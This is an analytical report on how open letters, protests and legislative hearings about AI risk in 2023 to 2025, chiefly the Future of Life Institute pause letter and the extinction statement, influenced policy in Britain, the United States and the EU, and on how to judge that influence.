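# Open letters, protests and legislative hearings on AI risk, and their effect on regulation, 2023 to 2025

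## How outside pressure reaches policy, and how to tell whether it did

Between 2023 and 2025, scientists, company employees, campaigners and lawmakers used open letters, street protests and public hearings to press governments to act on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. The risks they named ranged from fraud and biased decisions to extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Much of this pressure fell on officials in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, and some of them acted. It is harder to establish whether they acted because of the pressure, since AI companies and foreign governments were lobbying the same officials, who were also trying the new AI products themselves.

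Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which an issue gets policymakers' attention, before they decide anything about it. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies a well-known theory of this process, the Multiple Streams Framework, to American AI policy. The theory describes three activities that run more or less independently. People argue over which conditions count as problems, often after a striking event or a new statistic. Specialists work up possible solutions, mostly out of public view. Meanwhile the political climate shifts with the public mood, interest groups and changes of government. A proposal gets onto the agenda when somebody joins the three, which in practice means having a workable solution ready while the problem is in the news and the government is receptive. Letters and marches mostly affect the argument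 over problems and the political climate, and few of them include a draft law.

### What a letter, a protest and a hearing can do

An open letter is easy to organise, and no official has to answer it. Its influence depends on who signs it, because eminent signatories give reporters a story and ministers someone to cite. News coverage can then spread the subject much further. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* describes an experiment in which news stories raised Twitter discussion of the broad policy areas they covered by about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over a week. That discussion was among the public and would still have to reach officials to affect policy. A letter also puts a demand in writing on a known date, so anyone can later compare it with what a government did.

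A protest shows how many people care enough to turn up, even when few do. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) describe two models of how protest affects lawmaking. In the first, public opinion has more effect on legislation when there is more protest. In the second, a movement changes policy only when it has both public support and mobilisation. Under either model, a march without wider public support should achieve little, though Bernardi and colleagues caution that researchers had tested these ideas in only a few countries or on a few issues.

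Legislative hearings differ from open letters and protests because lawmakers convene them. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts American hearings into legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation hearings, which all share the formal purpose of gathering information for a committee. A committee can hold a legislative hearing before anyone has introduced a bill, and its members don't have to write one from the testimony, or amend and vote on one that already exists. Investigative hearings usually involve allegations of wrongdoing. They tend to be more confrontational, and witnesses are more likely to appear under subpoena and on oath. The chair has wide latitude over how a hearing runs. A hearing is therefore evidence that a committee thought a subject worth its time, and it gives witnesses a chance to press for further action, but a committee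 can hold many hearings without legislating. In Britain, select committees of the House of Commons question ministers and outside witnesses and publish reports. By convention the government replies to these reports, but it doesn't have to agree with them.

### Who can make a binding rule

A binding rule is a statute, regulation or order that carries a legal penalty for breach. In the UK, Parliament passes statutes, but a bill that ministers oppose rarely gets through, because the government normally has a Commons majority and controls most of the timetable. Ministers can also make regulations under powers that an existing Act gives them.

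In the United States, a bill becomes law if both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most contested bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Federal agencies write regulations under powers Congress has delegated to them. An executive order directs those agencies, and it binds a private company only where a statute already gives the president authority over what the company does. States can also pass their own laws, unless Congress displaces those laws, which is called preemption.

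In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, can amend a proposal and must both agree to it before it becomes law. An EU regulation then applies directly in every member state.

Campaigners in London needed above all to persuade ministers. Those in Brussels in 2023 needed to get a draft law amended, and American campaigners who failed in Washington could lobby a state government.

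### The law in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so at the start of 2023 most politicians had known of it for only a few weeks. The EU was furthest along. The Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, and Parliament and the member states were still working on it. The UK had no law on frontier AI, and the US had no federal one. In a March 2023 white paper, UK ministers chose to rely on existing regulators. General laws on matters such as data protection, fraud and consumer safety still applied to AI products in all three places.

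American states had been more active on AI than Congress. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) counted nearly 150 AI-related bills in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, and found 19 possible cases of enacted legislation in a national database. Much of this legislation concerned governments' own use of AI, and other measures covered areas such as insurance pricing and automated vehicles. They found that the early bills often won support from both parties, in part because neither party had yet settled on a position on AI.

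Schiff analysed 63 strategic AI documents that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Nearly all the events and statistics cited to show a problem were economic or geopolitical. The documents often raised ethical concerns, but usually in general terms. Almost all of them called for public participation, yet most of the concrete recommendations assigned the work to experts in industry or government.

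When officials start with no position, almost anything they say next will look like a change, which makes influence easier to claim. Influence is also harder to prove, because officials would probably have said something about a product as widely discussed as ChatGPT even without outside pressure.

### Five levels of response

"The government responded" can mean anything from a minister's reply on the radio to a criminal penalty. It helps to separate five levels, in rough order of how firmly they commit a government:

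1. Attention: officials mention the issue, meet the people who raised it, or hold a hearing.
2. A changed statement: a government, minister, legislature or agency formally takes a position that differs from its earlier one. One politician's aside is not enough.
3. A voluntary commitment or a new public body: companies make a public promise to a government that no law enforces, or the government sets up an office with staff and a budget.
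4. A bill: a legislator or a government introduces a text that would bind people if it passed.
5. A binding rule: the text becomes law, with a penalty for breach.

A government can skip levels or fall back to a lower one. A higher level does not always have more practical effect, since a well-staffed public body may do more than a bill that dies in committee. At every level, it matters whether officials do what they promise. The Accountability Research Center's *When Does Responsiveness Add Up to Accountability?* calls an official's promise a response, and uses "responsiveness" only when the powerful follow through.

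### Five tests of cause

Suppose 500 scientists in some country publish a letter on 1 May asking for a licensing office for large AI models. On 20 May the technology ministry announces a new AI office, and both newspapers and the letter's organisers credit the letter. The ministry's budget papers later show that it had requested the office in February and planned to launch it on 20 May to coincide with a summit. One of the organisers had heard about the plan in April and hurried the letter out in response.

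The budget papers settle the matter because they record the position before the event. Such a record is the first thing to look for, since without it we can't identify a change. The second is timing. The response has to come after the demand, and should come before too many other events have happened. As the example shows, timing can rule out a cause far more easily than it can establish one.

Wording is often better evidence. If the February request described an office that would only fund research, and the May announcement gave it power to license models under a definition copied from the letter, then the scientists probably changed what the office does, even though they did not cause its creation. But the wording may also match because the same think tank briefed the ministry and drafted the letter.

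Decision-makers' own accounts can show what they read and whom they met, but officials have reasons to slant them. A minister may want to seem to have listened to scientists, or to seem hard to pressure. An account is stronger evidence when it comes from a document written at the time or goes against the speaker's interest.

Other causes may also explain a decision. For AI policy in these years, the obvious ones are the arrival of AI products, company lobbying, rivalry with other countries, and elections. The test is whether any of these would have produced the same decision, in about the same form and at about the same time, without the letter or protest. Usually nobody can answer with certainty. The case that outside pressure influenced a decision is strong if it passes all five tests, but it is a guess if it rests on timing alone.

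### What studies of lawmakers' attention have found

How often outside pressure changes policy is disputed. Page and Shapiro (1983) compared American public opinion with policy from 1935 to 1979 and found that the two often moved together, especially when a shift in opinion was large, lasting and on a prominent issue. They judged that opinion was often a proximate cause of policy. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, gathers articles published in 68 political science and sociology journals between 2000 and 2020 that estimate the effects of both opinion and advocacy. The most common finding is that neither influences policy. But according to the preprint, researchers showed so little interest in generalising that nobody knows whether the articles represent democratic policymaking as a whole. AI was suddenly prominent in early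 2023, but it was too soon to tell whether opinion about it would last, so even Page and Shapiro's more hopeful finding gives campaigners only modest encouragement.

Interest groups seem to gain more influence over the European Commission's agenda by stressing how much support they have than by stressing expert information. Stevens and Willems (2024) found this advantage in a study of 158 groups across 65 policy issues, though it depended on how prominent the issue was and how many groups were active on it.

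Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether the public, Congress and the media follow one another in discussing AI. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from 2017 to 2019. He sorted them by whether they presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or international competition, and a message could fit more than one category. He then tested statistically whether one group produced more messages in the same weeks as another, and used a second model to look for effects in later weeks.

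Increases in public tweeting about AI went with larger percentage increases in congressional tweeting than the reverse. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical week-to-week variation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more AI tweets that week, or about 22% above their average. When congressional tweeting rose by one standard deviation, public tweeting rose by 2.4%. Increased newspaper coverage went with a 13% rise in congressional tweets, while increased congressional tweeting went with an 8.5% rise in coverage.

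When Schiff analyzed each theme separately, public discussion of AI and innovation was still associated with about 20% more congressional tweets on that theme. For ethics, the estimated increase was 13%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half over the three years, while its share of the public's tweets rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Something other than #AI users in general must have brought ethics to Congress. Academics and advocacy groups are plausible candidates, but the data do not isolate their influence.

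Schiff warns against treating his results as proof of cause, since an outside event could have prompted both the public and Congress to discuss AI. People who tweet with #AI are also a poor sample of the public, and the data stop three years before ChatGPT. He did not treat AI safety as a separate theme, so the study offers little evidence about warnings of extinction.

A randomized experiment can separate the effect of a message from the effect of outside events. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral information with fact sheets. Both kinds emphasized either economics and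 international competition or social and ethical effects. The control message only described the think tank and linked to its website. Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked through to the material and who registered for or attended a webinar that December.

Expert information raised legislative offices' engagement by 28% over the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff give the second figure as 30% in a London School of Economics blog post, but in both accounts they treat stories and expertise as equally effective. Ethical messages did as well as economic ones. Offices engaged more if they were in better-resourced legislatures or in states with less experience of AI legislation.

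These percentages are relative to the control group. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control message (a made-up figure), 128 would have engaged with the factual one and 134 with the story. Engagement meant a click or a place at a webinar, which belongs at the first of the five levels. An aide may have made the click, and a legislator may go to a webinar to collect arguments against regulation. Schiff and Schiff did not measure whether anyone went on to sponsor a bill or vote for one, so the 34% rise in engagement should not be read as a 34% rise in votes. Interest could also be low. When Jacobson and colleagues followed up the campaign by inviting 7,355 state legislators to take a survey on AI, 129 offices (about 2%) took part.

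Adam Zelizer, who studies how legislators make decisions, told the Niskanen Center about an experiment that measured how information changed legislators' positions on bills. He met about 75 members of a Southern state legislature and briefed each on four real bills, picked at random from sixteen. An open letter is hard to test this way because legislators in the control group can read it in the newspaper.

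## The two open letters of spring 2023

In late March 2023, more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk and some of the best-known AI researchers, signed an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Newspapers around the world covered it. In May, the heads of three leading AI companies joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Officials responded to the first letter within days and were quoting the second by autumn, but the organisers had asked for very different things, and governments took up only some of them.

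### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-4, although much of the press coverage came a week later. The institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit, backed by Elon Musk's foundation, that works on large-scale risks from technology. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with the heads of several other nonprofits.

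FLI's main demand was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments were to impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. The protocols had to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Research on smaller models and the use of products already on the market could continue. FLI did not define "more powerful" in the letter. In the FAQs, it suggested applying the pause above some threshold of training computation, but gave no number.

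Near the end of the letter, FLI also called for oversight measures that did not depend on a pause. It wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, labels for synthetic content, and public funding for safety research.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. FLI's total was 27,565 on 5 May and had passed 30,000 by September. Besides Bengio, Russell and Musk, the signatories included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist John Hopfield. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed, as did three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

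Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefly appeared to have signed the FLI letter. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, reported that FLI had to remove false signatures, including Altman's and Bill Gates's. When he wrote, the list still included John Wick, the name of a film assassin, listed as a massage therapist. FLI said that somebody had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and that people had then maliciously added names. It tightened its checks and vouched for the signatories at the top of the list. The episode embarrassed the organisers but did not affect the signatures that mattered most to the press.

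### Seven proposals for governments

On 12 April, three weeks after the date on the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy paper that developed the letter's demand for oversight into seven proposals. FLI asked governments to act on them whether or not the labs paused.

FLI's most ambitious proposal was to regulate access to computing power. Training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the supply chain for those chips is highly centralised. FLI argued that governments could therefore monitor computation more easily than data, talent or algorithms. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised computing power. Governments would monitor data centres, and chip suppliers and cloud providers would have to check who their customers were.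 Software built into the chips would alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs.

FLI also wanted independent auditors to certify models before release if they were general-purpose, took a lot of computation to train, or were likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. National agencies would decide which systems to oversee, require impact assessments and enforce the results. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Each model would carry a hidden watermark so that its developer could trace a leaked copy. Governments would increase funding for safety research, which would receive at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratory. FLI also proposed standards to help people recognize synthetic content and chatbots.

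FLI conceded that governments might not manage all of this in six months. The April paper's influence on later laws is hard to trace, because its recommendations were, by FLI's own account, largely a consensus among AI policy experts, and some had already appeared elsewhere. The EU's draft AI Act already required assessments of high-risk systems before deployment. The plan for a national agency came from a 2021 article by the economist Anton Korinek. A British think tank and several Anthropic employees had proposed government monitoring of computation in 2022.

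### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories what they had hoped to achieve. They wrote the paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it was not peer reviewed. They emailed 143 people, mostly from the first hundred signatories with public addresses and the early signatories at MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

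Almost nobody signed the letter in the hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signatory expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he disagreed with almost every line, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. These signatories wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that regulators would change things but a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would help companies justify being cautious.

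These people talked about misinformation, fraud, job losses and the concentration of power in a few firms. Most of them did not expect an apocalypse either, and none thought AI could be left entirely to the free market.

About a quarter of those approached took part, and they may not resemble the thousands who signed later. Struckman and Kupiec also give a total of more than 50,000 signatures, nearly double FLI's own count from the same spring. Still, the admissions are fairly credible, because it is awkward to say you disagreed with a letter you signed. If many signatories wanted attention and regulation, the failure to get a pause was not much of a defeat for them. But in that case the letter was weaker evidence of expert support for a pause than the list of names suggested, and a minister reading it could not have known that.

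### Objections to the pause

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, raised mostly practical objections. It argued that a government-ordered pause would delay benefits in medicine, education and legal services, that no American agency had clear legal authority to order one, and that companies would immediately challenge it in court, possibly on free-speech grounds. Regulators would have to decide how to measure the size of a model, and companies would look for ways round the definition. Other countries would continue their work during the pause, and as the six months ran out, people would disagree over whether to extend it, end it or replace it.

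Brookings and FLI also disagreed about whether a government could detect a breach. Brookings argued that, unlike uranium and centrifuges, data and computing power are easy to get and have endless innocent uses, so a violation would be nearly impossible to spot without a whistleblower. FLI pointed to the thousands of specialised chips that the largest training runs need. Brookings was probably right about small training runs, which are easy to hide, and FLI about runs bigger than GPT-4's, which would have been much harder to conceal in 2023, at least from the companies supplying the chips. But the government had no system for collecting that information from the suppliers and could hardly have built one within a six-month pause.

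The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, objected on 6 April. It supported rules for AI but warned that undemocratic countries would use an American pause to get ahead, and cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 (Richards, 2023). FLI had already replied in its FAQs that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control. The point about catching up holds only if a pause ends after six months, and Brookings had good reason to doubt that it would.

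Another group of critics thought FLI was worried about the wrong things. The letter's first reference is to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models. One of its authors, the linguist Emily Bender, wrote on Twitter that the letter was "dripping with AI hype". As Hendrix reported, she shared FLI's concern about machine-made propaganda and agreed with some of the policy proposals, but she thought that talk of nonhuman minds replacing humanity helped companies sell their products. She and her co-authors then issued a joint statement asking regulators to focus on the conduct of the companies that build and deploy these systems. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also expected the letter to benefit the companies it was meant to restrain.

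Many of the critics nevertheless wanted more oversight. Alex Engler of Brookings found the letter's scenarios unrealistic but strongly endorsed independent audits of large models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, would have supported a pause that also covered systems already in use. The Chamber also wanted governance, but in a form acceptable to business. The argument about pausing was bitter, but the participants broadly agreed that governments should do something.

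### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its 22-word statement on 30 May. The signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They do not specify what should be done, who should do it, or by when.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers avoided FLI's trouble with false names by confirming each signature by email or in person.

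The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help. In a forum post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss in politics without seeming eccentric. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

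The difference between the two texts largely explains why Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the second. To honour the pause letter, each would have had to stop work on his company's next model. Any company that stopped alone would have fallen behind the others. Benjamin Kuipers, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to keep to it. Even if every company had paused, those with models weaker than GPT-4 could have spent the six months catching up with OpenAI.

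OpenAI had accepted in principle that the most advanced developers might need to agree "at some point" to limit the growth of computation. The Future of Life Institute quoted this view and replied that the time had come, but OpenAI evidently disagreed.

The extinction statement did not require a pause, so the three company heads could sign it and still approve larger training runs. Some critics suspected a commercial motive, since warning that a product might end civilisation also makes it sound extremely powerful. That is possible, but a company head who sincerely feared both extinction and falling behind would have signed the statement and refused to sign the pause letter, so the signatures reveal little about motive. The statement's effect is also harder to judge because it made no specific demand. We can check whether anyone paused for six months, but almost any speech or summit on AI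 safety could count as treating extinction as a priority.

### What officials said

On 30 March 2023, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the pause letter (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). She answered that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from October 2022, already dealt with several of the concerns. She added that a wider federal process was under way, but she had nothing to announce. The reporter then quoted a researcher who had warned that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, partly at his delivery, and she returned to the federal process.

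On 4 April, Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre told reporters that President Biden believed companies were responsible for making sure their products were safe before releasing them (Rev, 2023, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre 4/04/23 Transcript*). The official position had barely changed, even if her statement can look like a response to the letter, because the Blueprint already recommended testing before deployment and allowed for the possibility of not deploying a system at all. A month later, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and two other AI companies (Boak, 2023, *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks*). By then the letter was one of many things drawing political attention to AI.

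Other politicians responded to the warnings but did not endorse a pause. A group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own open letter in April, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the idea of a pause, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, publicly addressed the extinction statement.

In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat to humanity on a par with nuclear war, and that the world must take their warnings seriously. His source was very probably the Center for AI Safety's statement, which had made the same comparison two weeks earlier, since FLI's pause letter did not mention nuclear war. He also favoured an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which neither letter had called for.

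The link is even clearer for Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September, she quoted the extinction statement and called for an international panel of experts on AI, like the one on climate change. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how institutions assess extreme risks, observes that by the time of her speech extinction had become a topic in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. The subject had drawn laughter in the White House press room six months earlier.

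The statement therefore passes the test of wording, which few open letters do. Its demonstrable effect was on how senior officials talked, which belongs to the first two of the five levels of response. Von der Leyen's quotation cannot explain the AI Act, because the Commission had already proposed the Act in 2021 and Parliament had voted for its own amendments in June 2023.

### The organisers' own assessments

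The Future of Life Institute (FLI) admitted in its newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that "a pause never materialized" and that competition between the companies had, if anything, become more intense. It was more positive about governments. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), it claimed to have started the global conversation about AI risk and listed what had happened since: a stronger EU draft law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a signatory quoted there, complained that there had been "lots of photo opportunities" but no new laws.

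The same week, the news site Axios similarly concluded in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* that the organisers had failed to win a pause but had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Axios that the forthcoming British summit was the best hope of slowing AI down, a softer goal than a six-month halt. He dismissed companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and hoped for American legislation in 2024. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the letter's organisers of "virtue signaling" and thought they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

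By the first anniversary, the United States had issued an executive order, 28 countries had made a declaration at the British summit and the European Parliament had approved the AI Act. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) welcomed all three but still thought the most powerful systems were largely ungoverned. He wrote that the companies had not paused and had probably accelerated.

Both lists of achievements consist of things that happened after the letter, which is little evidence that the letter caused them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has made two claims that are more specific. In its FAQs, FLI wrote that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had used the letter to press member states for faster progress on its AI ethics principles. Those principles were older than the letter, so at most FLI gave UNESCO an occasion to promote them. FLI's *Developing possible AI rules for the US* reports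 that several proposals in Congress reflected the institute's April 2023 paper. That may be so, but much of the paper came from elsewhere, so a resemblance alone cannot show that the proposals drew on it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of both texts worried that dramatic warnings would draw attention away from harm that AI was already doing. In an editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later called the fears of extinction exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. FLI and the Center for AI Safety both replied that present harms mattered too. Much of FLI's April paper is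 about discrimination, scams and misleading chatbots.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on members of the public. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a uniform newspaper style, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed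 up likelihood and impact, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose slightly in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, whereas under the distraction theory concern about them should have fallen. In every group of the third experiment, including the one that had just read about extinction, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

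In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. In the larger third experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Reading about extinction does not seem to consistently make people care less about immediate harms, though the experiments could have missed a small effect.

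The participants answered soon after reading a handful of headlines, which is very different from following months of news coverage. They had also lived through a year of public argument about extinction before the first experiment, so even the control group may have absorbed some of it. Most importantly, a survey respondent can rate two problems as serious without choosing between them, whereas a committee with time for only one more hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. To find that out, someone would have to compare how governments divided their staff, money and hearing time between the two kinds of risk before and after spring 2023.

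## Britain's change of position in 2023 and the law that did not follow

In March 2023 British ministers treated extinction from AI as an unlikely danger that officials should monitor. Eight months later Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, hosted an international summit on frontier AI and opened a public institute to test the most capable models. He did not propose an accompanying law. Labour promised one before it won the 2024 election, but by September 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

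### What ministers thought before the letters

On 29 March 2023, the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper that set out its policy and invited comments. Newspapers were just starting to report on the pause letter, so ministers had almost certainly settled the text before the letter could influence them. The paper is therefore a good record of the official position before either letter had any effect.

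Ministers proposed five principles for AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. They planned for existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, to apply the principles, at first without any new legal powers. They expected to give regulators a legal duty later to take account of the principles, but only if the voluntary approach fell short. They judged that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They thought that putting too much responsibility on the developers would hamper innovation.

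The government mentioned existential risk in a box on how it would assess risks. A central team would watch for dangers that no single regulator covered, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking). Ministers also explained there that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk.

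Ministers went further than in the rest of the paper by suggesting that officials might track the amount of computation developers used to train large language models, possibly through "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". They asked the public whether measuring computation would be useful. The Future of Life Institute published its own proposal for monitoring computation two weeks later, so it could not have claimed to have introduced ministers to the idea if Britain had gone on to pass a law with a compute threshold.

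### A taskforce changes its purpose

The government body that eventually became AISI also predates the letters. In the white paper, ministers wrote that they had already announced this body, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of British foreign and defence policy. Digital Policy Alert's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023) dates that document to 13 March, nine days before the date on the pause letter.

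Some of the pressure for a taskforce had come from the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the council sent ministers a memo urging rapid action on foundation models. Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023) expanded it into a longer briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity*, the following April. They warned that a few large companies controlled the technology and that the longer Britain waited, the harder it would be to catch up. They wanted a national capability that would help British firms, encourage public services to use AI and protect national security. It would also be a "proving ground" where experts could test models before deployment, which is close to what AISI later did. Most of the harms they listed were familiar, such as bias, false information, loss of privacy and job losses.

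On 24 April, Sunak gave the taskforce its first £100 million. The UK government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was mainly about growth and "sovereign" capability. Ministers cited predictions that AI would raise global GDP by 7% over a decade, and research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth. The taskforce was to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers also wanted Britain to set a global standard for AI safety, but they presented safety largely as a way to give businesses and the public enough confidence to use AI.

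A month later, on 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed voluntary steps the companies might take and risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce. The prime minister's office had therefore referred to existential threats from AI six days before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, the scientists' best-known warning.

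Sunak responded quickly to the extinction statement. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that he shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that he had met the heads of the major AI companies the week before to discuss safeguards and what type of regulation to introduce.

On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited experts' warning the previous week that AI might endanger humanity in ways similar to pandemics or nuclear weapons. It also mentioned the Downing Street meeting, the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May and Britain's position as a leader in AI.

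On 18 June the UK government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair. In April he had written a widely read article in the *Financial Times* about the race to build "God-like AI", which he feared could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. According to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a key focus in the months before the summit. AI companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for this work. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies that built foundation models.

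Within eight weeks, a body that ministers had set up mainly to help Britain use AI had taken on the job of studying AI's dangers, with the same £100 million. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* later said that the body's purpose had always been to evaluate, discuss and mitigate AI risks. That is hard to reconcile with the April plans for procurement and public-service pilots. By September the government had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce.

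### How far the official view moved

Sunak gave his fullest explanation in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) on 26 October, a week before the summit. He quoted the extinction statement in full and warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told people not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, but said the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it did.

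This is much the same estimate as in March, when ministers had already described the risk as unlikely but very grave, but their view of what the government should do about it had changed. In March they had assigned it to a monitoring team that did not yet exist, whereas in October Sunak treated it as a reason to hold a summit, set up an institute and propose an international panel of experts modelled on the climate change panel.

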